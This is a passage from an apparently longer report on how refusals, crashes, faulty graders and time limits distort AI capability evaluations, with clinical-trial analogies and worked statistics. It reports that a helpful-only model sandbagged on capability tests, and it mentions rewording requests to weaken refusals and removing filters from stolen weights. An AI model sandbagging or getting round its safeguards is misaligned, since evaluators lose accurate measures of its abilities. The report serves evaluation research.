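Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the change to verification alone, because the date and the provider's systems may also have affected the results. Luna's score fell by 7 points between the tests, so refusals cannot fully explain the change. But the first ranking exactly matched the models' order by number of refusals, so it would have been poor evidence that Sol was the weakest of the three.

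Dropping the refused runs from the first test would have ranked the models in the same order as the later test. Sol solved all 11 of its remaining runs, Terra 77 of 78 and Luna 93 of 107. But these rates are 13 to 14 points above the later scores. Part of the excess may come from how Kassianik and colleagues identified refusals. They checked only failed runs, using content-filter records and a search for phrases of apology or inability, so a model that tried, failed and then apologised could count as having refused. Dropping such runs removes real failures but no successes, which makes v too high.

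Surveys can produce the same reversal. In Marino and Pagano's data from Senegal, women appeared about twice as likely as men to have HIV, but 15.5% of women and 24.5% of men had no test result. If everyone without a result were HIV-positive, women would be about a third less likely to have it than men. Marino and Pagano claim only that the missing results leave open which sex is more likely to have HIV, not that this extreme case is true.

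### What repeated attempts repair

When a model gets several attempts at each task, evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that it solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success in each run and gets ten independent runs per task, it should solve

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

of the tasks at least once.

Now suppose that the model refuses in 30% of runs, independently each time. Its chance of success per run falls from 20% to 14%, and pass@10 becomes

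1 − 0.86^10 = 78%.

Suppose instead that the model refuses 30% of the tasks every time and never refuses the others. It can then solve at most the remaining 70%, and pass@10 becomes

0.7 × (1 − 0.8^10) = 62%.

The average pass rate per run is 14% in both cases, so an evaluator cannot use it to tell which case applies. If refusals are independent, increasing the attempts per task from 10 to 15 brings the share of solved tasks back to about 89%. If the model always refuses the same tasks, no number of attempts can raise the share above 70%.

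The distinction applies to broken runs too. A brief network failure may spoil only one of ten attempts at a task, but a missing file or a faulty grader can spoil all ten. Evaluators therefore need to know both how many runs are invalid and how those runs are distributed across tasks.

The limited evidence suggests that some models refuse persistently. Claude Fable 5 refused all three runs of each of the 39 Cybench challenges, and Kassianik and colleagues describe its 0% score as the result of a policy filter, not evidence of zero ability. In DISCERN, which sorts related tasks into 32 groups, the same model refused every task in 12 groups, none in 16 and some in four. Random refusals would rarely produce so many groups in which the model refused either every task or none. Some of this clustering may come from the test procedure, because Huang and colleagues skipped certain tasks after earlier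 refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test of nine models on 71 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The institute concluded that if the model had not attempted a third of the tasks, nobody could say whether it could solve them. Repeating each task ten times did not solve this problem where the model refused every time.

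### Where the analogy with drug trials fails

A non-inferiority trial compares at least two groups, whereas most AI capability evaluations test one model against a fixed margin. With two groups, some of the error can cancel out. In the example where both models refused in 40% of their runs, the newer model's score fell by 20 points, but the difference between the models fell by only 8. An evaluation of the newer model alone would have been off by the full 20 points.

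A refusal also differs from a switch to the other treatment. A model that refuses usually produces nothing, so its score moves towards zero rather than towards the other model's score. A refusal is more like a patient stopping all treatment for a disease from which nobody recovers untreated. Mo and colleagues found an exception to dilution when only patients on the new treatment stop in this way. The usual warning about dilution therefore doesn't automatically apply when only one model refuses.

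Systems that can pass refused tasks to another model are an exception. Huang and colleagues reconstructed such a system from their recorded results by using Claude Opus 5's results wherever Fable had not completed a task. The combination scored 74.9 out of 100, against 75.6 for Opus alone. Fable had completed only 110 of the 203 tasks, so the combination and Opus alone had identical results on the other 93. This is like crossover in a clinical trial, and the small gap is weak evidence of how Fable compares with Opus.

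The most useful difference from a clinical trial is that evaluators can repeat a run. They can restart a crashed task from the same initial state or change a prompt that triggered refusals, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the start of a trial and try again without the side effect that made the patient switch treatments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments and their AI institutes, notes in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators seeking the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. It asks evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

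Researchers can use repeated runs to measure g instead of assuming it. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a way to do this for factual questions. The researchers first let a model answer or decline each question, then ran the same questions again with a prompt that required an answer to all of them. The model's accuracy in the second run on the questions it had declined in the first is the counterpart of g.

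This method was designed for models that decline because they are unsure. A model that refuses for safety reasons may keep refusing under a new prompt. A prompt that overcomes the refusal may also change how well the model performs, so the measured rate may not hold under the original prompt. Still, AI evaluators can check their assumption in a way that most clinical researchers cannot.

The two fields also differ in which error is cautious. Clinical researchers often consider it conservative to count missing patients as treatment failures. Borrmann, Peto and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the Design of Phase III Clinical Trials of Antimalarial Drugs*, warn that in a non-inferiority trial this can make an adequate new drug appear inferior, because it reduces the trial's statistical power. Suppose two malaria drugs each cure 95% of patients, and 10% of patients in each group are lost to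 follow-up. Counting the lost patients as failures lowers both rates to 85.5% and makes the confidence interval for the difference about 60% wider, so the new drug is less likely to pass. Borrmann and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which missing or unreadable results obscure a real difference and allow a worse drug to pass.

Exam-style benchmarks use the same rule for a similar reason. *JMed48k* (2026), a test based on Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and software errors as incorrect. It calls this conservative because a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping difficult questions. A score that is too low errs on the side of caution when the claim is that a model knows enough medicine to pass.

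In a test for a dangerous capability, the same rule makes the reassuring conclusion more likely, because each refusal or crash counts as evidence that the model cannot do the task. To be as cautious as the clinical researchers, an evaluator would have to count every invalid run as a success. With 60 runs and a margin of 10%, the evaluator could then accept only one invalid run, because two successes put the upper bound at 10.1%.

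## How far do refusals lower measured capability, and when should they count?

How much refusals lower a score depends on how many runs they affect and on the counterfactual pass rate g. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for refusals in the 6,390 transcripts from its 2025 test of nine models on 71 hacking tasks. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B.

### What AISI found in the transcripts

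Each task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model had to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The model could run Python code and system commands, analyse compiled programs with two other tools, and check possible flags without limit using a "submit" tool. A run ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. If the model wrote a message without using a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

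A4 and B5, the newest models from their respective developers, each solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. That was two to four times as many as models from early 2024, which therefore solved roughly 14% to 28%.

Most transcripts in the study had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of those from a model called B4 had around 800. In these long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 usually typed into the submit tool. The scaffold treated each submitted refusal as a wrong flag and let the run continue. B4 used the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 runs, or about 85 times per run.

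AISI therefore declined to judge B4's ability on the tasks it had not attempted. The team thought B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate if it had attempted them, but had no data to show this.

If B4 refused 30% of its runs, its average success rate per run could be at most 30 points too low. The share of tasks it solved at least once could be too low by more than that. For example, B4 might have failed a task nine times and refused it on a tenth run that would otherwise have succeeded.

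Some of the refusals probably lowered B4's score very little. AISI plotted one run per model on ten tasks that no model had solved, and on seven of those tasks B4 hardly used Python or system commands. Eight other models had tried the same tasks ten times each without success, so B4 would probably have failed too. If it refused mostly the hardest tasks, g would be low and its reported score would be nearly right.

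The newer model B5 is harder to assess. A keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy flag, a warning from the developer's systems, in 31%. Between 31% and 41% of transcripts therefore contained at least one of these, depending on how much the two groups overlap. But the search counted a transcript if the words appeared once, and B5 may have carried on after a warning. When AISI used another model to check B5's messages on ten unsolved and ten solved tasks, it found almost no refusals. B5's share of invalid runs could therefore be far below 31%. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, mentions the 10% and the policy flags but omits B4's 30%, the clearest case.

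### When a model gives up

Three models, A1, B2 and B3, made an initial attempt at some tasks and then stopped. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress without using any more tools. Their messages had a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On the ten unsolved tasks, long messages tended to appear where tool use declined.

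AISI used GPT-4.1 to check each message in the transcripts for such statements. On the unsolved tasks, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 said that the task could not be solved with the information provided, asked for more information or gave the user instructions.

It is debatable whether these runs were invalid. A hacker who gives up after wrongly deciding that a system is secure has failed, and a model that gives up may have run out of ideas. But the model may also have stopped because the prompt or scaffold suited it badly, and AISI thinks that different prompts might have increased tool use. It suggests that a fault could be defined as a failure that would disappear with slightly more effort to draw out the model's ability. An evaluator can test for this by changing the prompt and repeating the run.

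The study did not include that step, so it provides no estimate of g. AISI also acknowledges that it had no strict procedure for reading transcripts, ran the automated checks on only a subset of them, and only spot-checked the results. Checking ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per type of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost about £2,100, which seems affordable for an important safety test. Inspect Scout, AISI's transcript analysis tool, now includes scanners meant to distinguish safety refusals from inability.

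### How much refusal rates vary

*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of the separate stages of a hacking attack, reported far fewer refusals, with six in 648 runs where models had to write or revise an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw). Even if all six runs would otherwise have succeeded, counting them as failures would have lowered the average success rate by less than one percentage point.

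Refusal rates can differ just as much between tests of the same model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks dangerous biology requests before they reach the model. The later version answered all 322 questions on practical virology and refused only 0.1% of samples in a test about especially dangerous human pathogens. It was less willing to carry out work with tools. It partly or completely refused 23% of runs that asked it to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA order screening, and it refused most runs on the majority of nine protein design tasks.

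On a 96-question test of rare expert knowledge, the GPT-5.5 version scored 53.2%. The older GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, but it refused about 16% of the samples. If refusals counted as zero, its score would be about 48%, and a reader would conclude that the newer model knew more. These scores don't show which model knows more, because GPT-5.4's accuracy on the samples it refused is unknown.

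### Refusals that contain answers

SecureBio found that refused runs often still produced at least part of an answer, although the usual formula assumes they produce nothing. In the protein design tasks, the model would say that it could not help, suggest a less harmful alternative, and then provide information that also met the original request. In the DNA screening task, it typically submitted a partly correct answer even when it had refused.

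These partial answers make it possible to set a lower limit on how well the model did in refused runs. Let b be the share of runs that contain a refusal, and s the average score when everything the model submitted counts. The runs without a refusal cannot contribute more than 1 − b to the average, even if all of them earn full marks. The average score in the refused runs must therefore be at least

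(s − (1 − b)) / b.

For example, if 80% of runs contain a refusal and the average score is 35%, the other runs can contribute at most 20 points, so the refused runs must average at least 15/80, or about 19%. On at least three of the nine tasks, SecureBio reports an average score higher than the share of runs without a refusal. On the task of planning the whole design process, every run contained a refusal, so every point the model earned came from a refused run.

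The model would presumably have done at least as well if it had cooperated fully, so this lower limit should also apply to g. An evaluator who gives zero to every run with an apology discards direct evidence of the ability being tested. SecureBio's "refusal-corrected" scores also leave out this evidence, because they exclude these runs.

### Measuring g with a model that does not refuse

The simplest way to estimate g is to rerun the refused tasks. *PentestEval* repeated each refused run with the same input and did not count the original refusal as a failure of ability. Rerunning works only when refusals are occasional.

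For persistent refusals, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse. A developer can create one, called a "helpful-only" or "railfree" version, by training the model to comply with all requests. The evaluator can then repeat the refused runs on this version with the same tools, time limits and scoring. If the training changed nothing except the refusals, the share of these repeated runs that succeed is an estimate of g.

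This would repair the earlier test with 60 runs, no success and 40 refusals. The 20 valid runs alone gave an upper bound of 13.9%, above the 10% margin. If the helpful-only version also fails all 40 of the refused runs, the probability of seeing no success at all is

(1 − v)^20 × (1 − g)^40,

where v is the success rate in the valid runs. The overall success rate is p = (v + 2g)/3, and for any given p this probability is largest when v and g are equal. It can therefore never exceed (1 − p)^60, and the upper bound returns to 4.9%. The evaluator no longer has to assume that the valid runs represent the rest. As in the original calculation, the claim would survive one success but not two.

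Switching off a provider's filter is easier than retraining a model, but it removes only some of the refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* counts the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. In one set-up with GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks that LatchBio classes as routine, and the model refused another 20%, which was a third of the tasks that reached it. If the model refused the blocked tasks at the same rate, a third of all these tasks would still end in refusal with the filter off. The share could be higher, since the filter presumably blocks the requests that look most dangerous.

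### Scores with and without safeguards

Some developers have published results for models both before and after adding safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, credits OpenAI with reporting both for its o1 model, including on chemical and biological threats, and notes that Anthropic has tested "low-refusal" versions of its models. It also criticises OpenAI for not having published, at the time, a safety document for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *deep research system card* later reported separate results before and after mitigation for a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. That comparison measures how well a safeguard works, so it cannot give a value for g on a hacking or biology task.

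SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is a closer match. It covers the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI presented as its release candidate and a railfree version of the same model. An evaluator can therefore compare the two versions task by task and attribute more of the difference to refusals. SecureBio publishes the full scores in a separate technical report.

Other tests measure only the model without safeguards. AISI disabled cyber safeguards in a 2026 test involving GPT-5.6 Sol to measure maximum capability, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*. Such a test may be enough to support a claim that a capability is absent, but it can't show how much refusals would have lowered the score.

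The Cybench results from Kassianik and colleagues, who tested three versions of GPT-5.6 before and after a verification check, allow a rough calculation of g without helpful-only models. If refusals alone caused the change in scores, then

g = (p − s) / b,

where s is the score in the first test, with refusals counted as failures, and p is the score in the second.

| Version of GPT-5.6 | Refused in first test | First score | Second score | Implied g |
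|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 106 of 117 runs | 9.4% | 87.2% | 86% |
| Terra | 39 of 117 runs | 65.8% | 85.5% | 59% |
| Luna | 10 of 117 runs | 79.5% | 72.6% | −80% |

The figure for Luna is impossible, so something besides refusals must have affected the scores. The formula divides by b, which magnifies such disturbances when refusals are rare. A change of 7 points in the second score moves the estimate of g by about 80 points for Luna, 20 for Terra and 8 for Sol, so Sol's figure is fairly robust to a disturbance of that size. Sol could probably have completed most of the runs it refused, and its first score of 9.4% was almost no evidence of inability.

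### Whether the retrained model is still the same model

Training that removes refusals can change other behaviour too. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* compares helpful-only models with their ordinary counterparts on sandbagging and other behaviour. When given a goal that conflicted with accuracy, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. It put the assigned goal first, whereas the ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their counterparts or less.

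If a helpful-only model sandbags during a capability test, or if retraining has damaged its skills, the estimate of g will be too low and the absence claim will look better supported than it is. Evaluators can check for this by giving both versions tasks that the ordinary model accepts and sometimes solves. If the ordinary model solves 70% of these tasks and the helpful-only version solves only 50%, a low g on the refused tasks may reflect damage from the retraining.

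This check needs tasks that the ordinary model solves fairly often. In the example with 60 runs, the ordinary model failed all 20 valid runs, so if the helpful-only version also failed, nobody could tell whether it had lost any ability. Easier tasks from the same field would be more informative, although they can't rule out a problem that appears only on dangerous tasks.

### Who will be using the model

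Even a perfect estimate of g does not settle whether to count refusals, because that depends on the estimand, particularly on who is expected to use the model. The strategies in the ICH E9(R1) guideline, published in the United States as the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), can also apply to refusals. When an ordinary user asks a released product for help and receives nothing, the refusal is itself a failure, so a composite strategy fits.

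When a refusal contains a partial answer, a treatment policy strategy fits better, and the evaluator would score whatever the model provided. In SecureBio's protein design tasks, an ordinary user would keep the useful part of the answer, so a score of zero would understate how much the product helps.

Someone who has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the provider's filter and retrain it to comply. This case calls for a hypothetical strategy, which means estimating what the model could do if it did not refuse. The same applies to a user who gets past the released product's refusals, although the provider may still be able to detect that user and close the account.

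| Who is using the model | Strategy for refusals | What the evaluator should score |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user of the released product | Composite if refusals contain no help, otherwise treatment policy | The product with its safeguards, including any help given in refused runs |
| A user who gets past refusals | Hypothetical, with the provider's other controls in place | A version that complies, within the limits on use that the provider can enforce |
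| Someone with stolen or retrained weights | Hypothetical, with no filter and no trained refusals | A helpful-only version, with the tools and time such a person could have |

Under the guideline, researchers should state exactly which hypothetical they mean. The phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. "If the model had not refused" is similarly ambiguous. The model might have complied because the provider switched off its filter or because somebody retrained it, and its success rate could differ between the two cases. Someone with the weights could also train the model further on the dangerous subject, so even tests of a helpful-only version may understate what that person could achieve.

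Dropping refused runs doesn't match any of the three cases. It is closest to a principal stratum strategy limited to the tasks the model would attempt, and an attacker has no reason to stick to those tasks.

### The case for counting refusals as failures

The best argument for counting refusals as failures is that they happened. A hypothetical score, for what the model would have done had it not refused, describes a system that most people will never be able to use. Fleming (2025) makes a related complaint about clinical research, where many trials now propose to analyse their main outcomes with hypothetical, principal stratum or while-on-treatment strategies. The FDA document also questions whether regulators should care what would have happened if patients who stopped a drug because of side effects had carried on, and adds that being unable to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence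 that the patient could not have done well.

A model that gives up on a task may do so because it can't solve it. If evaluators excuse such runs, they need to judge why the model stopped, and the result they expect may influence that judgment. Counting every unsuccessful run as a failure leaves much less room for this bias. It also means that scores reflect safeguards that work. A company that has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests has reduced the risk from ordinary users, and a test of the helpful-only version alone wouldn't measure that reduction.

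These are good reasons to report the released product's score, but that score doesn't measure ability. Suppose one model never refuses and solves 20% of dangerous tasks, while another would solve 80% if it tried them all, but refuses a random three-quarters. Both score 20%. If somebody steals the weights and removes the refusals, the second model will solve 80% of the tasks, while the first will still solve 20%.

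*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) finds the reverse problem in AI agents that operate phones, which can look safe because they are unable to act. It separates unsafe actions from failures to do anything useful, which made up 66% to 83% of all failures in four groups of scenarios. A test that recorded only harm would make many of these agents appear to have good judgment.

The hypothetical strategy also meets the main condition in the FDA guideline, under which such a strategy is more acceptable when researchers understand why an event would be different in practice than in the trial. For stolen weights the reason is clear, because the thief controls the software and doesn't need to keep the filter. For a determined user of the released product it is less certain. SecureBio found that rewording a request sometimes weakened refusals, but it did not systematically test the safeguards and does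 not know whether a highly motivated user could get around them.

Whether to count refusals as failures matters most when a company uses a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability to decide which safeguards it needs. If refusals partly caused the low score, the company could conclude that the model is too weak to be dangerous and relax the training or filters that produced them. For that decision, the evaluator should score a version of the model that complies. A score that counts refusals as failures can still support the narrower claim that ordinary users get little dangerous help from the product as released. The evaluator would have to retest that claim whenever the company changes the safeguards.

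## Would crashed runs and runs with failing tools have succeeded anyway?

The counterfactual pass rate g, the share of invalid runs that would otherwise have succeeded, depends on the kind of fault. If a network failure hits runs at random, the lost runs would have succeeded about as often as the others. If machines crash mainly when a model is struggling, g is lower. If a grader rejects correct answers, g can be close to 100%, because the model may already have solved the task.

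### What happened when Anthropic raised the memory limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic reports that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

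The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The leaderboard's provider tolerated short overruns. To measure the difference, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict limits to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from strict limits |
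|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the limits | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| No limits | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the limits removed almost two-thirds of the errors, but the success rate did not rise detectably. Anthropic concludes that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. It says the model explored, hit the memory limit and lost its container, but "was never on a path to a correct solution". If so, g was low, and counting these crashes as failures barely distorted the score.

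The scores alone cannot show whether g is low, because they are compatible with any value from 0% to 100%. Errors fell by 3.7 points and success rose by about 2, which at face value would put g at around one half. But a 2-point rise with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +7 points. That interval includes both zero and 3.7 points, the gain if every repaired run had succeeded. The case for a low g rests on what Anthropic observed in the runs themselves, but Anthropic does not report how many were heading for failure.

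Whatever g was, the crashes cannot have lowered the score under strict limits by more than 5.8 points.

### When extra memory changes the task

Between three times the limits and no limits, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but success rose by almost 4. If every repaired run succeeded, that would explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. Apart from chance, the rest must come from runs that had failed without an infrastructure error. According to Anthropic, the extra memory let the model use approaches that had not worked before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

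In one task, for example, an AI model must fit a Bayesian network, which is a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing standard data science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the AI model has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

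Whether a crash from running out of memory should count as the model's failure depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. It should count if the aim is to measure how well a model works on a small machine, because the model chose an approach that needs a large one. If the evaluation tests whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, the memory limit should match the computer that person could obtain. Anthropic recommends a ceiling at which extra memory prevents crashes without noticeably raising scores, and suggests three times the stated limits for Terminal-Bench 2.0. That ceiling is sensible for comparing models on a leaderboard, but showing that a model lacks a capability requires a more generous limit.

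The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix reported bugs in real software projects. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic says the effect was smaller because these tasks need fewer resources. Other Claude models showed effects in the same direction on Terminal-Bench, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies.

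### What repairing the tasks revealed

Anthropic changed the machines but not the tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for defects in the tasks. They used AI agents to gather bug reports and transcripts, propose repairs and check that a known-correct solution still passed. The benchmark's maintainers reviewed the results. The team found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

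They then ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but no combination moved more than three places in the ranking. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order.

In 16 tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed about what counted as a solution. Twelve had suffered from drift, which means that something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since its release. Eight had problems with the environment, mostly too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one defect. Grouping the published pass rates by defect shows how differently the repairs affected them:

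| Defect | Tasks | Average pass rate before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and grader disagree | 8 | 31% | 57% |
| Environment problem | 4 | 36% | 41% |
| Drift | 8 | 45% | 40% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 28% | 51% |

The largest gains came where graders had been rejecting valid solutions. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on the task polyglot-c-py and from 0% to 53% on sam-cell-seg. On its own, the original 0% on sam-cell-seg would have looked like strong evidence that none of these models could do the task.

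Tasks with only an environment problem gained about 5 points, but with four tasks that could be chance. This fits Anthropic's finding that a moderate increase in memory has little effect. The tasks with only drift became slightly harder to pass. In six of those eight, the repair included fixes to the reference solution, which the tested models don't see, so there was little reason to expect a gain. On one of them, a broken build had caused the grader to accept wrong answers, and the pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

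The stronger models benefited most from the repairs. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard ones, which weak models would rarely have solved even with a working grader. The two weakest combinations lost accuracy on version 2.1, while Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold gained much more than the general trend and climbed three places. So g tends to be higher for more capable models, and the same defect hides more of their ability. An absence claim depends on how high the success rate is, so the stable ranking gives little reassurance that such a claim is correct.

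### Crashes and time limits that do matter

Environment faults can lower scores. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier repair by the Chinese AI company Z.ai, which reported that environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One fix installed a system utility whose absence had crashed the agent in the Claude Code scaffold.

A crash of that kind doesn't depend on whether the model was solving the task, so g should be close to the ordinary success rate. If all of the gain came from random crashes, about 9.5% of runs would have been lost, since 52.4 is 90.5% of 57.9. A memory crash is different because the model's own actions can trigger it.

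Time limits hide even more ability in some set-ups. More than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed on version 2.1 had run out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. Some timed-out runs had already finished the work, and 11.8% of those the researchers graded passed.

Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits by up to 32 times to see whether more runs would succeed. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2, a general-purpose scaffold, than in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The extra time closed most or all of that gap and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. These models could do many of the tasks but worked too slowly in Terminus-2 to finish within the normal limits.

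Smaller open models, such as Gemma 4 31B, solved more tasks as the time limit rose but levelled off at a lower success rate. An evaluator can therefore infer little about ability from a timeout without repeating the run with more time.

### Other cases of hidden ability

Kirgis and colleagues collected more cases in which faults lowered a score, including two that concern grading. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, where models reproduce the results of scientific papers, a grader that accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures come from posts on X, the first by METR and the second by Sayash Kapoor, one of Kirgis's co-authors.

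Such errors can affect many tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the test suite it uses to estimate how long a task AI models can complete, it removed 15 existing tasks and updated 53. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, opportunities for models to cheat, and scoring errors.

Kirgis and colleagues also state that adding missing tools "frequently improves performance by over 10%", and cite two sources. Transluce, an AI research organisation, improved results on a hacking test by 10% by installing missing Python packages. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found gains of up to 20% on SWE-bench from better scaffolds. Only the Transluce case involves missing software in an otherwise unchanged set-up, so these two examples don't show that adding missing tools frequently produces such gains.

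Their own case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent for a simulated customer. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. After they excluded these tasks, the average pass^5 score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Pass^5 counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all five attempts.

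These two averages imply that the models reliably solved only 1.6% of the 25 faulty tasks. The 40.0% covers only the remaining tasks, so it doesn't measure how the models would have done on repaired versions of the faulty ones. If the faulty tasks were also harder than the rest, the score with them repaired would be below 40%. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost no model solved and tasks where stronger models did worse, and they checked only failed runs, so they could have missed faults that helped models succeed.

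It is also uncertain what counts as a faulty task. A team at Amazon that checked the same benchmark flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, and the two groups agreed on whether a task was faulty in 41 cases. Even so, both found problems in about half of the benchmark, so the original score was a poor measure of ability.

Random faults lower scores more under pass^5, which requires success in all five attempts, than under pass@5, which requires only one success. If a model could solve a task every time but random faults spoil 5% of its runs, it will succeed in all five attempts only 77% of the time, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something at all should therefore prefer pass@5.

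### Tool errors that occur and tool errors that cause failure

Kirgis and colleagues cite two sources for the claim that tool errors "account for upwards of 50% of failed tasks" in many evaluations, but neither source shows this. If broken tools did cause half of all failures, g would matter a great deal.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder test of software engineering, used GPT-5 to assign each failed run to a single category. GPT-5 attributed 42.0% of failed runs by Qwen3 32B, a small open model, to tool use, the highest share of any model. The share for Gemini 2.5 was 38.8%. This category covers a model's incorrect use of its tools, which is a lack of skill, not a fault in the test.

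The other source is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks and used GPT-5 to examine 1,634 transcripts from three of these: AssistantBench (web searches), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench. They looked for tool errors and environmental barriers, such as a crashed browser or a missing package.

| Benchmark | Tool errors in failed runs | Tool errors in successful runs | Barriers in failed runs | Barriers in successful runs |
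|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 32.1% | 24.5% | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 97.7% | 100% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 89.7% | 83.9% | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Every successful SciCode run contained a tool error, and so did almost every failed one, so the presence of an error doesn't explain why runs failed. On CORE-Bench, 83.9% of successful runs contained a tool error, so models must often have recovered from these errors or worked around them.

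Environmental barriers are more closely associated with failure. Much of the very large contrast on AssistantBench comes from the definition of a barrier, which counted a run only if it ended without a final answer and for no other listed reason. The figures for SciCode and CORE-Bench are more informative. Even on those benchmarks, some runs succeeded despite a barrier that GPT-5 had judged impassable, although a SciCode run counted as a success if the model solved any part of the task.

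Runs in which a model corrected an earlier mistake also succeeded more often. On CORE-Bench, the success rate was 28.8% with a correction and 9.7% without, and on AssistantBench it was 75.6% with and 51.6% without. This does not prove that the corrections caused the success, because a more capable model is probably better at both correcting mistakes and solving the task.

Other studies reach different conclusions about whether tool errors go with failure. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested models that operated business software through typed commands, and reports similar error rates in successful and failed tasks. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) reports that, for most models, more tool errors went with less success. Its count includes calls to tools that did not exist, and the paper attributes the pattern to models misunderstanding their tools. A model that doesn't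 understand its tools will make more errors and fail more often, even if every tool works.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that transcripts alone can't show whether fixing an error would have led to success or only exposed the next error. To find out, an evaluator would have to save the state of the run when the fault occurs, correct the fault and let the model continue. This would measure g directly, but they could not afford to do it.

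### Breaking tools on purpose

Introducing faults deliberately is a less resource-intensive way to study them. *UndoBench* (2026) pairs each run that has an artificial fault with a control run that has the same random seed but no fault. If the faulted run fails, the control run suggests what would have happened without the fault. The share of failed faulted runs whose control run succeeds estimates g.

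*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested models with unreliable tools. After a failure, the researchers gave the model a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools, which turned most failures into successes on a sample of 200 tasks. Most of the tasks were therefore still solvable, but the models had not worked out what was wrong, and even the strongest had this problem. Such failures have a high g if the evaluator is interested in the underlying skill, but they are real failures if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can work unaided with unreliable tools.

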